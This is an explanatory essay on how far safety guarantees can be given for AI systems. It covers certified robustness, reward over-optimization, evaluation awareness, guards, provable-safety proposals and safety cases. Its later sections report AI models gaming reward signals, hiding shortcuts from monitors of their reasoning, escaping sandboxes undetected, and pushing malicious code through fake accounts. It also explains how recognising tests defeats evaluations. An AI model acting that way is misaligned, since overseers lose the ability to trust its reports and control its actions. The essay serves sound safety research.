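*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) gives results for a version that removes most of the noise with an image-generating model before classifying. The table shows the share of photographs from ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, that the system classifies correctly with a guarantee.

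| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, best σ for each radius | With denoising, σ = 0.5 | With denoising, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 52.4% | 37.4% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 0% | 24.0% |

More noise extends the guarantee but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Without any attack, accuracy falls from 74.4% at σ = 0.5 to 56.0% at σ = 1. Sun and colleagues reduce this trade-off by choosing the noise separately for each picture. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) improves results by training the classifier to cope with the denoiser's mistakes.

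The zero in the table comes from sampling. Nobody can calculate p exactly, so Sun's team estimated it from 10,000 noisy copies and accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of error. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, they show only that p is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to 1.6 when σ is 0.5. The procedure took an average of 14 seconds per small picture on one graphics card.

A different method needs no sampling. Its certificate depends on the Lipschitz constant K, the most the score can change per unit of change in the input. In the 10,000-pixel example, K is 100, so a score of 50 is safe against any change shorter than 50/100, or 0.5. In a deep network, multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on K. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, which usually makes the certified radius too small to be useful.

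*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by using matrices that rotate a signal without stretching it. As two inputs pass through the network, the distance between their signals can shrink but never grow. This distance is therefore a one-way quantity and, unlike the loss during training, it limits what the finished network does on new inputs. The paper's networks have one to two billion parameters, while most earlier systems of this kind had at most 32 million.

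### What the certificates leave out

Both methods guarantee that the answer stays the same near a given input, but the length of a change is a poor measure of how much it alters what a picture shows. A photograph of the same cat from another angle is usually far outside the radius, while a fairly small change can make a picture show something else. The online essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Guy Gaziv and colleagues, who searched for changes that would fool networks already trained to resist attack. Two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130, but changes of length 30 also altered what people saw when they looked at the pictures briefly. Random changes of the same length had no effect.

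Text is harder still, because adding "not" to an instruction can reverse its meaning and you can't add Gaussian noise to a word. Researchers instead delete, mask or replace words at random. *CluCERT* (2025) does this for language models and keeps only the variants that preserve the meaning, but it describes the use of smoothing in text as limited. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies the image in a prompt but not the accompanying text. A more basic problem is that a certificate covers only small changes to a trusted input, and when a user writes the whole prompt, possibly thousands of words long, there is no trusted input to start from.

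Certificates are harder to rely on when an agent acts over many steps. If each certificate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a task with 1,000 steps could easily include a wrong one. Reducing that chance to one in a billion would fix this, and would lower the largest possible radius in the example only from 1.6 to about 1.4. But a single action, such as opening a web page, can replace the agent's next input entirely, and a certificate for the previous input doesn't cover the new one.

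Researchers disagree about whether better training could eliminate networks' vulnerability to adversarial inputs. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that networks would keep "weird squiggles", odd regions that a powerful search could find. Paul Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data. The essay leans towards Christiano's view, because the changes that fooled the resistant networks also made sense to people. One commenter replied that adversarial training needs a list of permitted attacks and the right answer for each attacked input. Image researchers have both because they allow only slight changes and assume that a slightly altered cat is still a cat, but a developer who wants to judge an AI system's plans has neither.

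### A designer who wants a hidden fault

The opponent can also be the designer. In an online debate about provable safety, an advocate proposed writing the design rules for bridges in a formal language. An AI system could then prove that each design follows the rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the system. A critic replied that the rules work only because the people who follow them want a good bridge, and that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could obey every rule and hide a fault the rules don't cover.

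The history of engineering supports the critic. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge met the accepted static requirements, so a saboteur who understood flutter could have submitted the same drawings with a correct proof of compliance. The steel in the wartime ships would probably have passed the required tensile tests, so a proof of compliance would have been correct there too.

The advocate agreed that current practice would not withstand powerful adversaries, and called for proofs that cover every attack open to a specified class of them. The advocate cited the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 after a ship lost power and hit it. Another participant thought this would be especially hard to prevent by proof. Power supplies never fail on a circuit diagram, so a proof about the diagram would have missed the danger. The advocate answered that designers can still put limits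 on the probability of a physical failure and on the damage it does. That is reasonable, but somebody still has to list the possible failures, and a saboteur will look for one that is not on the list, so proofs are less useful against a designer who exploits the rules than against one who breaks them.

### Engineering against opponents

Engineers who protect buildings from bombs design for a specified threat, such as a charge of a certain size at a certain distance, because they cannot rely on statistics of past loads. A macroscopic law still applies, since the peak pressure depends mainly on the distance divided by the cube root of the charge's weight. A charge eight times as heavy therefore produces about the same peak pressure at twice the distance. But the guarantee depends on fences and guards to keep the load within the specified limit, and it fails if someone gets past them.

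Designers may also assume that an attack destroys a column, then check that the rest of the building stands. A building with 40 columns needs 40 such checks, or 780 if the attacker can destroy any two. In the 10,000-pixel example, there are about 10³⁰¹⁰ ways to move every pixel up or down by ε. The worst one is easy to calculate for a linear classifier but not for a large network. Cohen's team reported in 2019 that no exact method worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal signals.

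Cryptographers assume that the opponent knows the whole design and lacks only the secret key. In place of a macroscopic law, they use a hardness assumption, for example that no feasible computation can find the prime factors of a large enough number. They try to prove that anyone who could break the system could also solve the hard problem. Such a proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as they fit its model of what the attacker can do. Much like a phenomenological law, the assumption usually rests on a record of failed attempts to solve the problem. It can turn out to be wrong; for example, a large quantum computer could factor such numbers quickly.

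Nobody has a comparable proof for a language model. Such a proof would need an exact definition of a harmful answer and good evidence that inputs that produce one are hard to find. The evidence so far suggests they are not hard to find, since determined attackers can still get past the safeguards of leading language models.

However, cryptography can protect some of the systems around a model. If a bank's server accepts a payment only with a digital signature, and the model never has access to the signing key, an adversarial input cannot make the model forge a signature in any feasible amount of time. The attacker would have to persuade whoever holds the key to sign.

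## Systems that adapt to the test

Testing a property assumes that the specimen will behave in service as it did in the test rig. This assumption can fail by accident, as it did when an earlier overload strengthened the Comet's test section. Unlike metal, a system shaped by adaptive optimization can change in whatever way would pass the test. Adaptive optimization is a search or learning process that changes its behaviour in response to the test or constraint placed on it. This problem differs from adversarial inputs, which come from an opponent outside the system, because here the system itself, or the process that made it, adapts to the test.

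### Volkswagen's emissions software

Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test. In that test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. When the steering, speed, running time and air pressure matched the test conditions, the software switched the engine to a mode that kept nitrogen oxide emissions low. On the road, the engine ran in another mode and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

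The cheat came to light through measurements on the road. In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen offered a software update, and California's regulator tested the cars again. The regulator's engineers put a car back on the rollers but kept repeating one part of the official schedule, and the emissions climbed as the test went on. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted using the cheating software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

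More tests of the same kind would not have helped. Regulators could have tested a thousand cars on rollers and found low emissions with little scatter, and a reliability index calculated from those results would have looked excellent.

### Goodhart's law as a result of selection

Volkswagen's engineers meant to deceive, but a test can lose its value even when nobody does. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them for control. Goodhart's law is now the name for the more general idea that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

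Selection alone can raise scores more than it raises quality. Suppose each answer from a language model has a true quality V, and a grader gives it a score U = V + X, where X is the grader's error. V and X are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance. If someone keeps only answers that score 2 points above average, their true quality is on average 1 point above average, and the other point is grader error. In general, the real share of the gain is the variance of V divided by the sum of the variances of V and X.

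In this case, harder selection still improves the answers, though by less than the scores suggest. Some experiments have found a worse result: as selection gets harder, quality rises and then falls.

### The over-optimization curve

To train a language model on human preferences, developers often use a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Its score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a developer optimizes this proxy too hard. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which the team used to train smaller proxy models.

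The simplest way to optimize against a proxy is best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The team measured how far this moves the model from its starting point by the KL divergence, the average of ln(P/Q) over the new model's answers, where P is an answer's new probability and Q its old one. Let u be the share of answers that score below a given answer. Keeping the best of n makes that answer nu^(n−1) times as likely as before, and averaging the logarithm of this factor gives

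KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score, which stands for true reward, followed the curve

true reward = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the measurements. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, all the gain has gone. The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

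| Answers to choose from, n | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The chosen answer's proxy score keeps rising all the way down the table, so the proxy gives no warning of the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, d(α − β ln d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so the team could predict the peak for proxies of different sizes. The peak came at nearly the same KL divergence when they replaced the language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion.

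*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits training methods that use people's preferences directly, without a separate reward model. The paper used another model's judgements in place of the gold score. A parabola in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. They treated the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal curve with standard deviation σ, and proved that no method can gain more than

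σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

Here K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the data, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Like Carnot's limit, the bound holds for any method of using the data. It also suggests setting K to about ln(pM), since a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimization. The largest possible gain grows slowly with more data. If pM rises from a thousand to a million, the logarithm doubles and the largest possible gain rises by only about 41%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

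### Laws about how a guarantee fails

These curves are themselves macroscopic laws. Each relates a few bulk quantities, holds for models of different sizes, and has constants that a laboratory can measure. They describe how a guarantee fails, as a fatigue curve does for metal. A developer who knew α and β could set a limit on d, much as the Norwich committee did for steam pressure.

The constants are hard to measure in real training. The experiments had a gold score for every answer, but in real training that score corresponds to human judgement, which is expensive and which the model might learn to mislead. If people cannot tell a good answer from a persuasive bad one, a curve fitted to their judgements will peak in the wrong place.

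KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of load. Reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to the other. Gao and colleagues warn that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence, much as Maxwell's demon produces a large effect with a few well-informed movements of a door.

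### Catastrophic Goodhart

Many developers penalize KL divergence from the starting model during training, hoping that a model that stays close to it cannot exploit the proxy's errors much. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether this works depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. Very large errors are extremely rare in a light-tailed distribution such as the normal curve, while in a heavy-tailed one the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential.

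Suppose the proxy's error exceeds t in one answer out of t², for any t above 1. This is a heavy tail, and answers whose error exceeds t have an average error of 2t. A new model gives the same answers as the old one, except that in a small share of cases it picks an answer whose error exceeds t:

| Threshold t | Share of answers replaced | Rise in average proxy score | KL divergence | Largest possible rise if errors were normal |
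|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 | 0.02 |

The last column assumes a standard deviation of 1, for which the average error can rise by at most √(2 × KL). For comparison, choosing the better of two answers has a KL divergence of 0.19. With heavy tails, the proxy score can rise without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero. The average true quality stays about the same because nearly every answer is unchanged. Kwa and his co-authors call this catastrophic Goodhart. Limiting the divergence does not ensure that true quality improves, because a model can stay within the limit and earn a huge proxy score without being any better.

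The result also holds without KL divergence, when someone accepts only answers that score above a threshold. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the quality, raising the threshold eventually brings the average quality of accepted answers back to that of unselected ones, because an enormous score is most likely due to an enormous error. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, the true quality can grow without limit as the KL penalty gets weaker, provided that quality has no upper limit.

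So far the evidence on reward models is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and the scores looked light-tailed on ordinary generated text. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. But the proof that light tails are safe requires errors to be independent of quality, and the team thinks real errors probably are not. The heavy-tail theorem shows only that bad models exist within the KL limit, not that training will find them.

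A developer can prevent the catastrophe by capping the reward, since a bounded score cannot have a heavy tail. But the capped reward can still be wrong, so a model can get 10 out of 10 for an answer that deserves 2.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model can also adapt to a test by working out that it is in one, somewhat as Volkswagen's software did. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

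A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily act differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls a model evaluation-invariant if it behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested, and complains that Anthropic published little about how far Mythos 5.2 falls short of this.

Recognising tests could greatly increase a model's chance of passing them. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of tasks that it takes to be real and never on tasks that it takes to be tests. If it recognised no tests, its chance of passing all 1,000 in a series would be about 1 in 23,000. If it recognised 95% of them, the chance would be 61%. Testers could compensate by running 20 times as many tests, but if the model recognised every test, no number of tests would reveal the misbehaviour.

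Training can also teach a model to hide what a test looks for. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, the model took about four times as many silently at the end as at the start. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, open mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the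 reasoning probably caused the drop.

This small run did not contribute to any released model, but it shows Goodhart's law applying to a safety measurement. Counting open mentions of shortcuts was informative until training started to reduce the count.

Penalizing a model for diverging from its original version may even encourage concealment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to cheat on their tasks during reinforcement learning. When trained with this kind of penalty, called a KL penalty, the model cheated while writing in its reasoning that it was solving the problem properly. One plausible explanation is that innocent reasoning was closer to what the original model would have written, so it was penalized less.

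### Measuring what the system cannot change

One reply is to test a property that the system cannot influence. Volkswagen's software could change the Passat's exhaust during a test, but not the chemical reaction that removed nitrogen oxides from it. The car injected urea, and removing each gram of nitric oxide takes about a gram of urea. A car that used 5 kilograms of urea over 10,000 miles therefore removed at most about 5 kilograms of nitric oxide, whatever its software did. An inspector who knew how much nitric oxide the engine produced could have calculated the minimum amount that escaped.

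This reply assumes that the system cannot affect the property and that the property determines the harm. For the car, a balance law linked urea to pollution. No equivalent is known for most harms from AI, but restricting a system's access to the outside world can rule out some of them.

However, an AI agent may find a way around such a restriction. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Afterwards, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The December tests included a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can do. According to 凤凰网, Mythos 5.2 refused to try to break out in 64% of runs. When it tried in the weakest version of the sandbox,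 it escaped without alerting the monitor 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor detected nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

### Measuring internal state

Another reply is to inspect the system's internals. After the scandal, the security researcher Felix Domke extracted the software from his own Volkswagen and found the code that checked for the test. A neural network has no such code to read, but researchers can train tools to translate its internal activity into words or scores.

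Anthropic used such tools in its own tests of Mythos 5.2. cheema reports that in 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. Such readings could reveal beliefs that a model never writes down. This is increasingly useful because, as OpenAI warns, models' reasoning about oversight may not stay legible in what they write.

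Relying on internal readings means assuming that they track the relevant belief or intention, in new situations as well as those used to build the tool, and that nothing has optimized the model against them. In the Google run, a penalty quickly spoiled the measurement, and selection has a similar effect. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest reading for deception, this best-of-n selection favours versions that the tool misreads as well as honest ones. Choosing among ten versions exerts far less pressure than a training run with millions of steps, but the chosen version's reading will still tend to look better than it should. A developer can reduce this problem by using one set of readings only for the final check, not for training or selection.

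### Making tests indistinguishable from use

A system cannot behave differently in tests if it cannot tell them from real use. More exactly, if the best possible detector, shown tests and real tasks in equal numbers, identifies them correctly with probability ½ + δ/2, then the rate of any behaviour in use differs from its rate in tests by at most δ. If the difference were larger, someone could use the behaviour itself as a better detector, by guessing "real" whenever it occurred.

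This guarantee does not require knowing how the network works inside or assuming that the model is honest. If the best detector is right 51% of the time, δ is 2%, so a model that never fails in tests fails on at most 2% of real tasks. But to guarantee a failure rate of at most one in a million, the best detector could be right no more than 50.00005% of the time.

The argument assumes that someone knows how well the best detector can tell tests from real use, and this assumption is weak. Developers can try only the detectors they have, and the model being tested may detect clues that those detectors miss. Developers can make tests realistic by replaying real users' requests, but an agent's task also involves websites and other people's replies, which they have to simulate. Some situations, such as a first real opportunity to seize control of a data centre, have no records to replay.

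Regulators solved the problem for cars by testing emissions on the road, which the European Union has required for new models since 2017. This works because one car's excess emissions do little harm during the test. A developer can also monitor a deployed AI model for minor misbehaviour, but cannot let catastrophes happen in order to measure how often they occur.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

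The July incident also shows a risk of making tests and real use hard to tell apart, because a model can mistake real use for a test. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the situation, Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

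## Which kinds of AI safety claim could take this form

If a model can detect that it is being tested, any claim based on testing is weaker, but developers can also base claims on other evidence. The table sorts four possible claims by what would support them.

| Claim | What would support it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| On requests like the tested ones, the model gives a dangerous answer at most once in a million | A large number of trials | Real requests differ from the tests, or the model adapts to them |
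| The agent cannot spend more than $1,000 a day | A simple device outside the model | The agent finds a way round the device |
| Two robots never collide, in a given mathematical model of a factory | A proof | The factory differs from the mathematical model |
| The model will not work against its users in any situation | No accepted method | A new situation brings out behaviour that the evidence did not cover |

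Most of the disagreement among researchers concerns the last claim, and how far the other kinds of evidence could go towards supporting it.

### Failure rates from testing

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when n ln(1 − p) equals ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

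p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n, because with any higher rate, n passes in a row would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. A thousand trials without a failure give a bound of 0.3%, and 3 million give one in a million. A single failure among the n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

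The same rule applies to hours of operation. To support the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a system would have to run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a catastrophic failure. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. A system that just met it would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but they thought few projects could afford more than ten copies.

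AI developers can run far more copies than that. A million copies of a model would accumulate 3 billion hours in about four months. Recognising the failures in those hours is harder. If a person needed one minute to check each hour of an agent's work, checking all of it would take about 25,000 working years. An automatic checker that missed one failure in ten at random would raise the bound on the failure rate only from 3/n to 3.3/n. But if it missed every failure of a certain kind, the trials would give no bound on how often that kind occurs.

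In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of surviving another t hours. By this formula, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten, but only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000.

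Greater confidence has to come from other evidence. Engineers can get some of that evidence for a beam by overloading it, because a beam that holds 300 kN will also hold 200 kN. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this reasoning requires continuity and an identifiable stress, and that software normally has neither. For example, a program that handles a long message correctly can still fail on a short one.

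Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the common faults show up first. In one military-style command system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold.

Whether redundancy offers a shortcut depends on whether programs fail independently. If three programs vote, and each fails independently on one input in a million, a majority fails on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, cited by Butler and Finelli, 27 versions of a program failed together much more often than independence would predict.

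One reason is that some inputs are hard for every version. Suppose one input in a thousand is hard, and each version fails on one in a thousand of the hard inputs and on no others. Each version still fails on one input in a million overall, but a majority now fails on 3 in a billion, a thousand times as often as before. Several monitors built from the same AI model would probably fail on the same inputs even more often.

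### Simple parts around a model

Developers can make stronger claims about a part outside the model. Suppose an AI agent can pay bills only through a small program that keeps the day's total, S. The program approves a payment x only if x is positive and S + x is at most $1,000, and then adds x to S. S starts at zero, and no approved payment can take it above $1,000. The agent therefore cannot spend more than that in a day, however capable it is. This holds for every sequence of requests, including any that an attacker chooses.

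This is possible because the program is simple. A reviewer can read all of it and notice that, without the check that x is positive, a payment of −$500 would allow more spending. The reviewer can also ask what happens if two requests arrive at the same moment. The program doesn't learn, so it will apply the same rule tomorrow. The developer can also replace the AI model behind it without repeating the review.

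Safety engineers call such a part a guard. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends a guard when checking a result is easier than producing it. Its example of a system with simple safe limits is a nuclear reactor, which operators can keep safe by measuring a few flows, temperatures and pressures, without modelling the core in detail.

They also prefer arguments from design to arguments from probability. A civil reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb because its core lacks enough fissile material, and this explanation is more convincing than a calculation that such an explosion is unlikely. Similarly, an agent with no connection to a payment system cannot make a payment.

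A guard protects only against what it can measure. It can check the amount of a payment, but whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do. A program that could judge this would be about as hard to certify as the model itself.

Guards also rule out a harm only if they control every route to it. The agent with the spending limit might persuade an employee to make a payment by hand. In AISI's tests, some models escaped from a weak sandbox.

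### Proofs about a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that AI systems come with quantitative guarantees built from three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** supplies a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

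For a self-driving car, the world model would include the road, the weather and other drivers, and the specification would be a ranked set of driving rules. During the journey, monitors would check whether the model's assumptions still held. If the assumptions failed, a backup system would take over and follow a smaller set of safety rules.

The world model and the verifier can each be more or less rigorous. A world model could be a trained simulator that nobody understands, a set of causal models that experts have checked, or a description that someone has proved consistent with the laws of physics. Because people are hard to predict, the model could allow each person a range of possible actions, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe whichever actions they take. The weakest verifier is an improvised test, and the strongest is a proof short enough for a person to read.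 Randomized smoothing falls between them because it combines a proof with an estimate from samples.

The main objection is that a proof applies to a description of the world, which may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini raised this in 1993 about software in general, and Dalrymple and colleagues quantify it. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1/10,000, this lower bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps but only 0.005% over 100,000.

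Somebody also has to estimate ε. Showing that it is at most 1/10,000 takes about 30,000 checked predictions without an error, by the 3/n rule. So a proof about the physical world can be no more certain than the estimate it depends on.

Nobody can yet estimate some harms well. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that biology is much too poorly understood for proofs of this kind, and that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown. This is a strong objection to a proof that a new DNA sequence is harmless, but a much weaker one to another of the proposals, a DNA synthesizer that provably refuses to make certain pathogens. If the synthesizer only has to compare each order with a fixed list, it is a guard, and the proof doesn't depend on understanding biology.

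Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, the world model can include its own uncertainty. Second, an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate prediction is possible. Third, every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, so it is better to write them down.

The last reply is right, but it doesn't make the assumptions true. The argument from dangerous plans is weaker, because an attacker only needs to predict the results of one working plan, while a verifier has to cover every plan the system might try. An AI's knowledge of the world may also be in a form that nobody can check.

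In 2024, the labour of writing proofs was another obstacle, even for simple programs. AI systems now write long machine-checked proofs, so the world model and the specification are the harder parts.

Max Tegmark, a co-author of the proposal, argues in *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds, as drugs are. AGI means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. He describes converting a small trained network into ordinary code, then proving that the code adds numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training data. But harm, unlike correct addition, has no exact definition. The comparison with drugs also supports a standard weaker than proof, because drug safety figures come from trials.

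### Can anyone write the specification?

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, has called the rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the dumbest mistakes that very smart people have made. In 2022 he suggested writing hundreds of pages on how an AI system should behave in each area of use and what errors are acceptable there.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies to him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*. Byrnes used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a probe that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions. Their models connected the tolerances of the components to the performance of the whole device. They also designed tests to produce measurements that could expose errors in the models,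 not just to show that the device passed.

Byrnes then imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud-computing business, because none existed. The AGI would be valuable because it could work out what to do without a specification.

He thinks listing only what the AGI must not do would not solve the problem, because a capable system could find loopholes in any such list. If developers knew how to make it follow the spirit of the list, they could replace the list with "Don't do bad things."

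Byrnes still thinks AGI needs engineering of this depth, because it has to behave well the first time it gets a real opportunity to seize power. Small steps may not help, just as safely testing a bomb at a tenth of its power doesn't show that the full-power bomb won't ignite the atmosphere. He suspects that the specification would have to describe the system's motives instead of its actions, and says he doesn't know how to write it.

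The comments on his post contain several replies:

- **Developers already write long specifications.** One commenter says that they grow as models become more capable. But in October 2026, OpenAI retired much of the detailed style guidance in its own and organized the rest around five values. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that more capable models need judgement where instructions run out, which partly supports Byrnes.
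- **Engineers could aim for narrower targets**, such as making a single model response resist certain attacks 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compares this to certifying a car on a dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres per hour. The car may be reliable there and still fail in cold rain.
- **Specifying unwanted outcomes may be enough.** A commenter recommends Leveson's methods for preventing accidents. If lightning must never strike a device, for example, engineers make sure that it is never outdoors in a thunderstorm.
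- **Many AI systems could check one another.** If 99.9% of them behave well, they might restrain the rest. This works only if their failures are largely independent, which is doubtful for copies of the same network.

Byrnes's argument depends on a wide gap between the conditions in which developers can safely test a system and those in which it will work. The gap seems real for an AGI that runs companies, but it is much smaller for a system that answers questions about insurance or one that acts only through guards. Achiam's proposal requires someone to describe acceptable behaviour in advance, which is realistic for those narrower jobs. They therefore disagree partly about which systems companies will build, and Byrnes expects the profits from fully autonomous AI to be too large for them to resist.

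### What assurance engineers ask for

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and several AI developers now include them in their frameworks.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked on safety cases for decades, divide engineering a critical system into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards, and write safety requirements. They then check that the requirements deal with the hazards, specify the design, verify the finished system, and assemble the safety case. Someone must judge how confident to be in the result. Reviewers record every doubt, and the engineers must either refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

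By their count, the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal explicitly covers only the environment, the safety requirements and the verification. Aviation experience suggests that the missing steps matter more. They report that no modern aircraft has crashed because verification failed, and they attribute the crashes to requirements that did not deal with every hazard. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, one faulty sensor could cause the software to push the nose down. The engineers had not dealt with that danger, so even a perfect proof that the software met its requirements would not have helped.

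This approach assumes that someone can list the hazards, which depend on where the system will be used. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know all its future uses. They suggest studying representative applications in detail and leaving much of the hazard analysis to the companies that build those applications.

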